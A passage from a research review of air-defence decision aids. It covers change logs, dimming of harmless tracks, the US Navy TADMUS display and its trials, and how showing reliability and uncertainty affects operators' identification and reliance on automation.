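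Marking changed aircraft with small red triangles reduced misses nearly as much as CHEX did, but participants with the triangles made more errors than those with any other display. These participants knew that an aircraft had changed in some way, but they guessed what the change was. An alert in an air-defence console should therefore identify the change as well as the track.

Participants used the replay about 30 times per scenario, with no decline, although it did not help them. This is a good reason to be cautious about the preferences officers express in interviews.

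These experiments favoured the log, however, because the researchers decided which changes counted as significant, and the software apparently detected all of them and nothing else. A CHEX user could score perfectly by reporting each new row. Smallman and St. John say that they did not address how to detect significant changes. In *Getting Back Up to Speed*, St. John and Smallman (2006) suggest simple "trip wires", such as a rule that fires when an aircraft does something on a fixed list. Such rules will miss changes that nobody thought to list, and a sensitive set could fill the log with trivial changes.

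The task also consisted almost entirely of spotting changes. Other researchers later put CHEX into a broader air-warfare simulation, where participants also had to assess aircraft and protect their ship. There the log made people more likely to miss changes and raised their workload. A busy officer has to look away from the map to read the table, and may not have attention to spare. The poor result in the more realistic task should count for more than the perfect score in the simple one. The log may still help when catching up is the main job, such as when a new watch takes over.

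The log also gives a one-sided history to an officer who uses it to judge what a track is. Apart from new arrivals, the 2005 log recorded only changes that make an aircraft look more dangerous, including descending, accelerating, turning towards the ship and leaving an air lane. A steady climb, like that of Iran Air 655, would not have triggered the altitude rule. An officer already inclined to see an attack could find support for it in every row. For identification, the log should also record changes that suggest a harmless aircraft, such as a climb, a turn away or a civilian IFF reply.

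The best place for the log depends on what the operator is doing. St. John and Smallman argue that pop-up windows are a poor choice because they hide part of the map and show little until the user opens them. A table at the edge keeps the map clear but takes an extra step to use. In a separate experiment on supervising a ground mission, they found that showing new messages on the map worked better, if the display hid the old ones. They suggest that a user returning from an interruption may accept some clutter to see new messages at once.

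### Dimming the tracks that seem harmless

A designer can also make a crowded display easier to read by dimming the tracks that matter least. St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays*, tested this with 27 experienced US Navy users in a realistic air-defence simulation. An algorithm continuously rated every aircraft's threat and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Users responded to threatening aircraft 25 per cent sooner than with an undimmed display, and the benefit was largest for threats towards the edge of the screen. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the display with dimming.

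The algorithm might dim an aircraft that matters. In this experiment, dimming had very little effect on which aircraft users judged to be significant threats, because they distrusted the ratings and checked some of them. Dimming makes these checks easy because it leaves the track in its place on the map, whereas a filter that removed the track would leave users nothing to check.

That protection depends on users having time to check dimmed tracks and suspecting that some are dimmed wrongly. In an invented example, dimming lets a crew respond ten seconds sooner to 19 threats out of 20, but the software wrongly dims the twentieth. The crew's average response is still faster unless it responds to the dimmed threat more than 190 seconds late. Yet if that threat is a fast missile, a delay of 30 seconds could be fatal, even though the average improved. Experienced users who expected errors avoided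 this delay in the simulator. A tired lieutenant who has watched the software dim airliners correctly for 12 hours may check much less. Screening by cue conflict has the same weakness.

Officers also get information about a track from its brightness before they read any cues. If early information shapes how they interpret what follows, they could see an ambiguous turn as hostile when the symbol is bright and innocent when it is dim. The experiment does not settle this, because it measured whether dimming changed judgements overall, and the effect Adelman found arises mainly on tracks with conflicting evidence.

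### Summaries written by AI

A language model could summarise a track's history in two or three sentences for an officer who has just looked back at the screen. No published experiment, even from 2025 or 2026, seems to have tested how the order of evidence in such a summary affects air-defence officers' judgements.

Hogarth and Einhorn's older theory gives a reason to run an experiment on summaries written by a language model. They expected early items to dominate when people judge a short, simple list once at the end, and a summary replaces a series of updates with a single judgement of this kind. If the model begins with "unidentified aircraft, no IFF reply", the officer may read the rest as an account of an attack. The model may also be sensitive to the order of its input. Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models used information at the beginning and end of a long input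 better than information in the middle. Much newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the finding is a reason to test a current system rather than evidence about it.

The officer's trust in the source could also matter. Entin and Serfaty (2017) studied 70 college-aged participants to see how the source of new information affects how people revise their views, in *Sequential Revision of Belief, Trust Type, and the Order Effect*. A comparable test for air defence would show serving officers the same track, with conflicting evidence, as raw cues and as AI summaries in two orders. It would record how they labelled the track and whether they decided to fire each time.

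## Simulator tests of the US Navy's TADMUS display

By 1996 the US Navy had a working display that showed rival explanations of a track side by side, as air-defence officers had requested in 1992. The display came out of TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress), a research programme the Navy set up after two accidents. In 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, which hit his ship with two missiles. A year later the crew of USS Vincennes fired on an airliner. An aid that only made officers quicker to fire, or only slower, would have made one of these accidents more likely.

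Researchers at a Navy laboratory in San Diego designed the display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who fights the ship on the captain's behalf. They tested it in a simulation of an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre.

### What went wrong at the existing consoles

The researchers began by watching crews use simulated versions of the consoles already at sea. The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf, where an aircraft of uncertain origin approached the ship, ignored radio warnings and eventually flew away. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, counted 148 errors in an expert observer's reports on ten pilot sessions. Crews lost the tactical picture 33 times, 18 of them in a single scenario. Nobody acted on a message sent within the team 21 times. In one scenario, people repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant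 a hostile aircraft's, much like the mix-up that analysts later suspected on Vincennes.

The supporting crew members' skill varied so much that it affected how well the captain and the tactical action officer could make decisions. For later experiments, the researchers filled four of the supporting positions with Navy personnel who worked for the research team.

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly then ran a formal baseline test with six pairs of serving officers, described in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (1996). Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 tracks that needed attention among the ordinary traffic. The researchers counted errors that could have cost lives or caused serious political embarrassment. The mean was 14, with a range from nine to 22. The paper does not make clear whether these counts are per scenario, which would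 mean an error about every two minutes, or per pair over all four scenarios, which would mean one about every seven. The officers carried out only half of the actions their rules of engagement required.

Most of the errors were failures to ready the ship's defences when an aircraft came within range to launch a missile, or to send a required warning. The researchers counted only two engagements as wrong, both of Mirage fighters. They judged these wrong because the officers had skipped the identification or the warnings before firing, not necessarily because the ship should have held fire. The aircraft in these scenarios flew off without revealing their pilots' intentions, so there was often no correct answer to whether the ship should have fired. The simulator could therefore measure how well officers followed procedure, but not provide a clean count of hits and false alarms.

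*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) concluded from the baseline tests that existing systems served experienced officers poorly. The consoles certainly demanded a lot of memory. As on Vincennes, an officer could notice that an aircraft was diving only by comparing its current altitude with a remembered one, often while cycling through three or four other tracks. Good officers made many errors in the tests, but the researchers had deliberately made the scenarios stressful. Because the tests included no second display for comparison, they don't show how many of those errors a different screen would have prevented.

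### The six modules

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe the prototype's screen in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. The top half was for deciding quickly whether to shoot at one selected track. The bottom half gave a more detailed analysis of that track and a list of all the tracks that needed attention.

**Track summary** gave the selected track's current bearing, range, course, speed and altitude. Existing consoles already showed these numbers, but the module labelled and aligned them so that an officer could find one more easily, at a glance. This improvement came from ordinary principles of screen layout more than from any theory of decisions. The module also showed whether the software classified the track as a threat.

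**Track history**, which the designers also called the track profile, was a graph of the aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship. The line showed where the aircraft had been, so the officer could see a climb or a dive without doing any arithmetic. The graph also showed the range of the ship's own weapons and the area from which the aircraft could launch a missile. The module was based on the recognition-primed model, with the officer recognising the shape of a flight path. Of the six modules, this one most directly corrects the fault on Vincennes, where the altitude read-out showed no trend.

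The launch area is a more doubtful feature because the software drew it for the worst case. In narrow waters, an airliner will often fly inside the launch area of a missile it does not carry. An officer who saw an early draft feared that showing launch ranges would suggest hostile intent and lead crews to fire too soon. Designers could reduce this risk by showing on the graph which weapon the software has assumed and on what evidence.

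**The response manager** sat beneath the track history and shared its distance scale. Each planned action, such as sending a warning, illuminating the aircraft with radar or readying a close-in gun, had a bar that ran from the earliest useful distance to the latest. A pointer moved along the scale as the aircraft approached, and colours distinguished finished actions from outstanding ones. If a warning is useful between 50 and 30 miles and the aircraft is at 35, the officer can see that there are five miles left in which to send it. At 420 knots, or seven miles a minute, that is about 43 seconds.

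This module displayed a coloured list of required actions to reduce omissions, the main type of error in the baseline test. It was based on the finding that stress reduces working memory, which makes it harder to remember what the crew has done and still has to do. The designers said they did not want to give officers a "checklist mentality", but the list closely resembles a checklist.

**Comparison to normal values** showed whether eight features of the track fitted a typical threat and a typical non-threat. A coloured chip marked each feature as a fit, a misfit or unknown. This supported feature matching, which naval officers had used for most of the assessments they described in the earlier interviews. If the officer moved the cursor over a chip, the underlying report appeared. The report on radar emissions, for example, might give the type of radar, the fighter that carries it and the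 missile that the fighter could launch.

**The track priority list and alerts** showed ten tracks in order of urgency, with the next action due and the latest alert for each. The list was a safeguard against overlooking tracks, as the baseline crews sometimes had. An officer who disagreed with a track's rank could check the last of the six modules to see why the software had put it there.

### Evidence for and against a threat

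That last module, called **basis for assessment**, listed the evidence for and against each explanation of a track ("threat" and "non-threat"), and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept that explanation anyway. The table applies this format to an invented aircraft.

| | If it is a threat | If it is not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Approaching and descending; no answer to warnings | Inside a civil air lane; no attack radar detected |
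| Evidence against | Inside a civil air lane; no attack radar detected | Approaching and descending; no answer to warnings |
| Assumptions | The pilot is using the lane as cover and keeping the radar off | The pilot is landing nearby and not listening to the warning frequency |

With only two explanations, the evidence against one is the evidence for the other, so the second row repeats the first. The repetition is useful because an officer who is convinced that the aircraft is attacking may never read the column for the other explanation. The second row puts the contrary evidence in the column that the officer does read.

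The assumptions are the more original part. In earlier experiments, Patriot and Navy officers explained away facts that conflicted with their first idea of a track. The module puts in writing what such an explanation assumes. For example, an officer who judges the invented aircraft to be an attacker has to accept that its pilot is flying in an air lane as cover. Reading this may not change the officer's mind, but it exposes an otherwise unnoticed assumption that somebody can check, perhaps by asking whether an airliner is due.

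The idea came from research by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who found that jurors arrange the evidence in a trial into a story and choose the verdict that fits it best. Jurors prefer a story that is coherent, covers more of the evidence and has no plausible alternative. The designers expected officers to do the same when the facts about a track were incomplete or contradictory. They also hoped to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing view, which a 1993 study had found in experienced naval officers. They thought a display could help because Army intelligence analysts had shown less of this bias when a display made explicit what was uncertain about the position of enemy units, although analysts usually have far more time than an air-defence crew.

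The early draft shows how a list of assumptions can also mislead. It offered three explanations for one aircraft: attack, harassment and distress. To accept distress, the officer had to assume that the aircraft's IFF, radio and navigation had all failed. That looks far-fetched beside attack, for which the draft listed only one failure, a faulty fire-control radar.

But one power fault could cause all three failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that each device fails on its own on one flight in 1,000, and that a power fault disables all three on one flight in 100,000. If the failures were independent, all three would occur together on one flight in a billion. With the power fault, they occur together 10,000 times as often. The British Tornado probably stopped answering IFF because of a power fault, so the risk is realistic. A window that lists assumptions should group those that a single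 fault could make false, and ideally show how often each assumption turns out to be true.

### Why the designers showed the state of the track

Hutchins and colleagues wanted status displays, which inform the user, rather than command displays, which recommend an action. They cited a 1992 finding by Andre and Wickens that people understood a system's state more accurately with a status display. Someone who receives only a command has to infer what situation might justify it. The designers thought an officer would want a mental list of reasons before ordering an engagement anyway, so the screen might as well supply them. Officers who had seen drafts of the display also wanted the raw data before deciding to fire, and the prototype let them call it up for any track.

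The prototype still gave some verdicts. The track summary labelled each track a threat or a non-threat, and the response manager named the next action to take, which the designers acknowledged was a command. They did leave out a bare recommendation to shoot. The threat label was in the top left corner, where many people look first, and the evidence for it was in the lower half of the screen. If early information biases how officers interpret later information, as the experiments with Patriot officers suggest, the label should have come after the evidence.

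### What officers said about the drafts

In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) showed drafts of the modules to seven commanding officers and nine tactical action officers. The officers averaged 18 years of service, and most had already taken part in a TADMUS experiment. They compared alternative designs, rated each window's usefulness and explained how they would use it. They agreed on few things, and they were judging still pictures, not a system they had used under pressure.

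The prototype included several changes the officers wanted. Drafts of the track history plotted altitude against time. Officers pointed out that weapon ranges and battle orders are given as distances, so the finished version used distance instead. The officers also disliked pressing buttons. One calculated that six actions in three minutes for each of three tracks would mean confirming an action every ten seconds. Several wanted the system to register completed actions automatically.

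Participants found the early evidence window useful, but less so than most of the other windows. Many thought it was nearly impossible to work out an aircraft's intent. One officer explained that a pilot sent to harass a ship would try to look dangerous, while a pilot who meant to attack would fly as innocently as possible. If he was right, the cues that best fit "attack" may point to the wrong aircraft. By 1996 the designers had replaced the categories of attack, harassment and distress with a simpler choice between threat and non-threat. This removed one difficult distinction, but the display would still list reassuring evidence about an attacker who imitated an airliner.

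The officers also had to choose between a full list of evidence and a filtered one that left out items supporting every explanation equally. Of the 11 who gave a preference, nine wanted the full list. The filtered list is better for telling the explanations apart, since evidence common to all of them does not help. But officers worried that it kept them from seeing everything the software had taken into account. Two officers suggested dimming the common items or listing them separately, which would meet both needs.

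One captain said he would need the display only when he had no time to read it, a dilemma that applies to most decision aids. He had also tried a table much like the comparison to normal values, and said training had shown that "good guys could be shot" if the user followed it blindly. Another captain defended the table because officers make such comparisons in their heads anyway. Both could be right, since a familiar way of reasoning can become more dangerous when a computer does it for the user and displays the result in colour.

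Rummel asked 11 of the officers how they would use the whole screen, and their answers fell into three groups.

| Style | Officers | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 5 | Examine the evidence about a track, then consider priority and response |
| Validators | 3 | Start from the software's priorities and suggested actions, then check the evidence |
| Reluctant users | 3 | Rely mainly on the map and the crew, using single windows if any |

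The three validators most closely resemble a Patriot officer with an engagement proposal on the screen. One said he would ask whether the system supported his own decision. Another would go straight from an alert about a fast aircraft to the response manager and treat the analysis windows as background. So the same screen could lead one officer to judge independently and another to look quickly for confirmation, and the designers could not control which.

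### The test against existing consoles

Kelly, Hutchins and Morrison reported the main evaluation in 1996. Eight experienced command teams worked through scenarios in the simulator, using the existing consoles either alone or with the prototype added. With the prototype, teams identified more of the critical tracks early in a scenario, took more defensive actions against imminent threats, and needed fewer exchanges to clarify what was happening. The researchers reported that all three differences were statistically significant. Hutchins and colleagues, in their description of the prototype, also call the improvement in decision-making significant but do not say how large it was.

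The participants were serving officers doing something close to their real job, which makes the result more persuasive than those of most of the laboratory studies so far. But eight teams are very few. Suppose we count only whether each team did better or worse with the display than without it. If the display made no difference, the probability that all eight teams would change in the same direction is about 0.8 per cent. The probability of a split at least as uneven as seven to one is about 7 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent limit for statistical significance. A sample of this size can detect a large and consistent benefit, but it is little help in finding out whether the display harms an occasional team.

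The increase in defensive actions could mean that officers recognised threats better, or only that the display made them readier to act. Seeing the worst-case launch area and a list of overdue actions on the screen gives an officer two new reasons to act. Extra defensive measures may be welcome when they are minor, like readying a gun, but locking a fire-control radar onto an airliner is more serious. To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters would need to fix each aircraft's identity in advance and count the actions officers took against harmless aircraft.

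Reminders alone might account for much of the gain. Officers in the baseline test forgot required actions, and the response manager listed them. The researchers also scored crews partly on whether they followed the rules of engagement, which were among the sources of that list, so displaying it should raise scores. Higher scores are a real benefit if the same actions protect a ship at sea, but they don't show whether the window of evidence for and against a threat helped anyone identify an aircraft.

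Hutchins and colleagues had planned to test the modules individually and in combination, which would have shown how much each contributed to the benefit, but the main evaluation added them all at once. *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments* (Morrison, Marshall and colleagues, 1997) discusses another way to evaluate displays of this kind, which is to record where officers look. If officers hardly glanced at the evidence window, it could not have produced much of the benefit, but frequent glances would not show that it changed their decisions.

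Having fewer clarifying exchanges also has drawbacks. The designers were pleased that officers could read a report on radar emissions without calling the operator who had produced it. They also described a captain who heard his tactical action officer order a warning and immediately saw why from the track history. Both cases saved time, but a conversation can bring out doubts that the screen leaves out, such as about a weak signal or the operator's own uncertainty. When two people consult the same display instead of each other, an error in the display is more likely to reach both of them.

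The prototype was unlikely to receive wrong data in the simulator, because the computer that ran the scenario fed its data straight into the display. At sea, the data would have come from the ship's sensors. Sensor and communication faults contributed to several of the accidents described earlier, including the Gettysburg shootdown and the loss of Flight 752. The evaluation did not test whether officers would notice that the evidence was wrong. The designers' account also describes no trial in which they planted a wrong threat label or a proposal to fire that the officers should have rejected. The results therefore don't show how the display would affect automation bias.

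The display's designers also evaluated it. They chose the scenarios, the measures and the comparison, and all three reflected the same theory of why officers fail. There is no sign that they misreported anything, and they were candid about the problems of measurement in their early papers. But a separate team might have included more cases in which the obvious explanation was wrong, or given the officers with ordinary consoles a paper list of required actions. If the list had removed most of the difference in performance, the case for the rest of the display would have been much weaker.

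### The second version, and what reached ships

The designers used the officers' comments to build a second version, DSS-2. It put the map on the same display as the analysis and extended the priority list from ten tracks to 18. One of the simplest changes was to shade the sea within 12 nautical miles of the coast. In the baseline test, many of the improper warnings went to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace, where the ship should not have warned them. The shading could prevent that error without any model of how officers reason.

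Schmorrow (1998), in *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, tested how easily people could operate DSS-2. He gave them small tasks, such as finding a particular track or working out whether an aircraft was close enough to launch its weapon. His targets were for users to complete 90 per cent of tasks, find the system at least somewhat easy to use, and be at least somewhat satisfied with it. DSS-2 met only the third target. All the participants enjoyed working with it and thought it would be a significant step forward. The experiments on high-speed replay showed the same gap between liking and performance, as people kept using a tool that did not help them.

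Better buttons and labels could fix many of the usability problems, so they are no reason to reject the ideas behind the display. Schmorrow did not study the quality of decisions. His usability ratings covered the map, the toolbar, the small read-outs for individual tracks, the track history, the response manager and the track summary, but not the window of evidence for and against a threat. That window is the module that bears most directly on identification, and its effect was not tested separately either.

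Around 2000 the San Diego laboratory turned to a more ambitious console, the Multi-Modal Watchstation. It surrounded the operator with several screens, listed pending tasks and prepared much of the work in advance, such as drafting warnings for the operator to approve. Glenn Osga and his colleagues tested it with air-defence crews and reported that smaller crews than usual could do the job. The Navy badly wanted smaller crews, but that is a different goal from better judgement. An operator who approves prepared warnings is partly back in consent mode and may approve them without thinking. Comparing whole consoles and crews also can't show what any single display contributed.

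In September 1998 DSS-2 was still a prototype, and the Navy planned a formal test aboard a ship for 1999. There seems to be no published account of the test's results or of the complete display being installed on an operational warship. The Navy did adopt one of the programme's training products, Team Dimensional Training, in which a crew uses a few fixed headings to review its own performance after an exercise.

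The side-by-side comparison of explanations did not survive even as a recommendation, since Liebhaber and Feher left it out of their 2002 guidelines.

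## Experiments on showing how reliable and how certain the system is

The TADMUS display let an officer inspect the evidence behind a "threat" label. An operator with ten seconds left may have to rely on the label alone, and would want to know how likely it is to be right. A display can show this with a number, a word or a change in the symbol, but each of these could refer to any of three quantities.

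An aid can show operators its average reliability, which is the share of all tracks that it labels correctly, or its confidence in its label for a particular track, which varies with the cues. In the 1985 simulation of Patriot and Hawk, for example, the computer's labels were more reliable when all four of its cues agreed than when only three did. To decide whether to fire, the operator needs to know the probability that the track is hostile given its label, which also depends on how many of the aircraft in the area are hostile.

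### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Suppose an aid labels 95 per cent of hostile tracks "hostile", and wrongly gives the same label to 2 per cent of harmless tracks. If 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile on a quiet day, the aid labels 9.5 of them hostile on average, along with 19.8 of the 990 harmless ones. A "hostile" label is right 9.5 times out of 29.3, or about 32 per cent of the time. During a heavy attack in which half the tracks are hostile, the same label is right about 98 per cent of the time.

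In general, if $b$ is the share of tracks that are hostile (the base rate), $h$ the share of hostile tracks that the aid labels hostile, and $f$ the share of harmless tracks that it labels hostile, then

$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{label}) = \frac{hb}{hb+f(1-b)}$$

| Of 1,000 tracks | 10 are hostile | 500 are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks with the label | 9.5 | 475 |
| Harmless tracks with the label | 19.8 | 10 |
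| Chance that a labelled track is hostile | 32% | 98% |
| Chance that an unlabelled track is hostile | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| Share of all tracks labelled correctly | 98.0% | 96.5% |

If the console prints "95% accurate" beside the label, a hurried officer will probably read it as a 95% chance that the aircraft is hostile. On the quiet day, that is three times the true chance. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and the officer has no other information, the right decision is to hold fire on the quiet day and to fire during the attack, but the screen looks the same in both cases.

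Printing the overall accuracy would be no better. It is slightly higher on the quiet day, even though most "hostile" labels are wrong then, because it also counts all the airliners that the aid correctly does not label hostile. An aid that never labelled anything hostile would be 99 per cent accurate that day.

The calculation also shows that developers should give priority to reducing false labels. On the quiet day, detecting every hostile track would raise the chance that a label is right only from 32 to 34 per cent, while halving the rate of false labels would raise it to 49 per cent.

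Nobody knows the base rate precisely, and it can change within minutes. In 2003 coalition aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so the average base rate was very low, but it would have been much higher just after a confirmed launch. A display could show the assumed rate and let the crew change it. But a frightened crew might set the rate too high, and the software would then produce a probability that looked official but was also too high.

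Counts are easier to understand than percentages. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people solved 16 per cent of problems like this one when the wording used probabilities and 46 per cent when it used counts. Even with counts, more than half the answers were wrong, and the participants did not face the stress of an attack. The software should therefore do the arithmetic and show the result, perhaps as "about 1 in 3 tracks with this label is hostile in present conditions".

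### Telling users the average reliability

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an aid is. The aid was a simulated version of IFF for infantry, mounted on a rifle, and it marked people as "unknown" if they did not answer. Twenty-four participants did a simulated combat task with and without the aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was.

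Participants who were told how reliable the aid was were better than the others at adjusting how readily they judged a target hostile. Participants who trusted the aid's feedback more also relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability did not predict their reliance. Wang and colleagues concluded that users should know how reliable such a system is.

This is good evidence that people can use the information, but only 12 participants received it. The experiment measured their willingness to call a target hostile, which can change without their getting better at telling friend from enemy. The researchers also controlled the aid's reliability, so what they told participants was true. In the field, the chance that an "unknown" is an enemy depends on how many friends nearby have broken transponders. A figure from normal operations would have been badly wrong on the night of the Gettysburg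 shootdown because the cruiser's IFF was faulty.

A display can update the reliability figure as conditions change. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared four ways of showing it, again for a soldier's identification aid. The displays used either a pie chart or a random mesh, a patch whose mixture of small elements represented the proportion, and placed it either in the identity symbol or separate from it. Participants used the displays in simulated combat in one experiment and looked briefly at still scenes in another.

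Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the target's identity and the aid's reliability. The mesh helped them distinguish targets better than the pie chart did, although in the second experiment it did so only at lower levels of reliability. Combining identity and reliability makes sense for air defence because an operator under pressure may read "hostile" and never look at a separate gauge.

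### Showing doubt in the symbol

A symbol can also show how certain the software is about one object. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) tested degraded icons, which become less distinct as certainty falls. Participants who had only these icons did better than those with the other displays on some measures and equally well on the rest. They evidently understood the icons without further help.

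Kirschenbaum, Schunn and Trickett (2014) describe the work as a radar identification task and suggest that such displays suit inherently spatial tasks. That may limit the use of degraded icons in air defence, where the operator has to judge both an aircraft's position and its identity. A blurred symbol could mean that the radar's estimate of the position is uncertain or that the software's identification is.

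Bisantz, Cao, Jenkins and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, used a game that resembles air defence more closely. Missiles, birds and planes moved towards a city, and participants decided whether to destroy each object before it arrived. The display used icon transparency and numbers to show the uncertainty of the computer's classifications. According to *Comparing uncertainty visualizations* (2014), a blog post about the experiment, scores were highest when a transparent icon showed the most likely type of object, and numbers shortened decision times. According to the post, no group had numbers alone, so the experiment cannot show whether the transparency was necessary.

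On an air-defence console, using transparency to show uncertainty would make the aircraft that most need a person's attention the hardest to see. It could also be confused with decluttering. In the Navy experiment on decluttering, the software dimmed aircraft that seemed harmless so that users could ignore them. A console that used both conventions would be dangerous, because an operator could not tell a doubtful track from a harmless one.

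The evidence on adding numbers or words is mixed. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, mentions a target identification task in which people did worse when a written confidence level was added to a graphic symbol. The reviewers suspected information overload. They also found that static displays generally supported decisions better than animated ones. Bisantz and colleagues (2005), in *Displaying uncertainty*, found few differences in performance between formats, but people did better when the information was more specific. The format may therefore matter less than how specific the information is, for example whether the display distinguishes 60 per cent confidence from 90 per cent.

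Information about certainty also has to be visible. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) describes a test on a tactical map, where an AI system identified targets and gave the probabilities of their identities. One design showed the probabilities in a label on the map, while the other marked the target with a dot that users had to hover over to read them. Situation awareness was better with the label, which ensured that users read all the relevant probabilities. The sample was small and the study compared only these two designs. Still, the result is unsurprising, and an operator with six tracks to judge has even less time to hover.

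### When showing doubt changes who gets shot

More information about uncertainty can change decisions without making them more accurate. *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (Riveiro and colleagues, 2014) is the most directly relevant of these studies. In an air-defence scenario, expert operators had a few minutes to identify objects from uncertain sensor data, and only some of them saw the uncertainty visualised.

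Those who saw the uncertainty display needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. But they also labelled more objects hostile or suspect and gave them higher priority. The researchers found no significant difference in correct identifications, misses or false alarms. They suggested that when safety is at stake, experts who see uncertainty assume the worst. An uncertainty display added to prevent fratricide could therefore make operators more ready to treat a friendly aircraft as a threat.

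Something similar may have happened with soldiers on foot. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested 36 active-duty US soldiers in virtual reality and analysed the data of 29. Each soldier had to decide whether a camouflaged figure walking towards them was a friend or an enemy. In one condition, a plain box surrounded the figure. In the others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed the software's estimate, from certainly friendly to certainly an enemy. The estimate became more accurate as the figure approached.

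The researchers expected the estimates to reduce errors and the dots to work best, but found little evidence of either. With the plain box, soldiers were careful about calling a clearly marked figure an enemy, which the researchers attribute to training against friendly fire. When the figure started far away, that caution disappeared with both kinds of estimate. "Enemy" judgements about distant, clearly marked figures were wrong an estimated 18 per cent of the time with the plain box and 33 per cent with the dots.

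The 95 per cent intervals for those two figures are wide (6 to 34 per cent and 20 to 47 per cent), so the size of the increase is very uncertain. The published figure for the bar lies outside its own interval, so it must contain a mistake. The researchers interpret the lost caution as greater trust in the software when the target was hard to see. That trust would be sensible if the software identified targets better than the soldier at that distance, but the estimate was also least accurate there. The effect could be stronger in air defence, because an operator looking at a scope can't see the aircraft at all.

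Stress makes the problem worse. *The Effect of cognitive load on decision making* (2014) reports that people who were also doing other mental work could still read the basic features of a graph of uncertainty, but reasoned less well about what it implied. An operator might correctly read "60% hostile" and still not realise that another radio call was worth the delay. A display could help by linking the level of doubt to a practised action, such as querying the aircraft again.

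### Why people get less from an aid than they could

People may use an aid poorly even when it is described clearly and truthfully. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how much of an aid's possible benefit people obtain. Their participants, recruited at an Australian university, judged whether images of mixed dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because one colour had only a 52 per cent chance of appearing at each point.

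On half of the 200 scored trials, participants first saw the judgement of an aid that was correct 93 per cent of the time. The instructions stated this accuracy, and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. In the first experiment (40 participants), the aid also showed a number indicating how strong its evidence was. The second (37 participants) left this number out. The third (36 participants) included it again and awarded points for correct answers.

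To compare these results with the best possible ones, Bartlett and McCarley used a measure of sensitivity called $d'$. It describes how well someone separates the two kinds of image, whichever answer they lean towards. A $d'$ of 0 is guessing, and 5 is nearly perfect. If a person and an aid make independent errors, and the person gives the evidence from each its proper weight, their combined sensitivity is

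$$d'_{\text{combined}}=\sqrt{(d'_{\text{person}})^2+(d'_{\text{aid}})^2}$$

In the first experiment, participants had a $d'$ of about 2 and the aid had a $d'$ of 3. Together they could have reached about 3.6, but they reached about 2.5. In percentages, the results were roughly as follows.

| Who decided | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Participant alone | 84% |
| Participant with the aid | 90% |
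| Aid alone | 93% |
| Best possible combination | 96% |

The aid raised participants' sensitivity by 0.48 in the first experiment and by 0.55 in the second, but they would have done better to copy its answer every time. Participants in the second experiment never saw the extra number, which made no detectable difference. They could have benefited from it by using a simple rule, such as following the aid when the number was high and their own judgment when it was low. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people ignored the number to save effort. The points did not clearly improve performance either.

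Participants did lean towards the aid's answer, but too weakly. If errors in both directions cost the same, a person should require their own evidence to favour "hostile" by at least

$$\beta=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the track is hostile given the aid's label. On the quiet day in the earlier example, $\beta$ is about 2, so the operator's own observations should be at least twice as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one before they agree with the label. During the attack, $\beta$ is about 1/47, and the operator should overrule the label only on very strong evidence. The participants in the dot experiments moved their threshold about half as far as they should have. Bartlett and McCarley note that Wang and colleagues' participants also moved theirs too little.

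Changing the display doesn't seem to solve this. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley varied the format of the aid's cues and found no effect on how much people depended on them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes mixed results from other studies. In one from 2022, showing a model's confidence as a percentage had limited effects on reliance when users also knew the model's measured accuracy.

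In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task that varied in difficulty, with aids that varied in reliability. Their performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People come closer to the ideal with poor aids because the best use of a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it, as *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) explains. Researchers have found similar inefficiency in simulated baggage screening and forensic face matching, so it is not limited to tasks with coloured dots.

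Participants in the dot experiments relied on the aid too little, whereas automation bias means relying on it too much. The same person can do both, wasting much of an aid's value over 100 trials and still accepting a particular wrong answer that they should have caught. The situations also differ, because participants could inspect each image themselves and got feedback within seconds, while a Patriot crew has little independent evidence and seldom discovers that a label was wrong.

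The 96 per cent benchmark also assumes that the person and the aid make independent errors. An operator who reads the same radar data as the software will often be misled by the same fault, so even a perfect operator would improve less on the aid alone. The score also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. An officer who hesitates to fire on a label that is right 93 per cent of the time would lose points in this experiment, but might be acting sensibly if the other 7 per cent are friendly aircraft.

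### When the stated confidence is wrong

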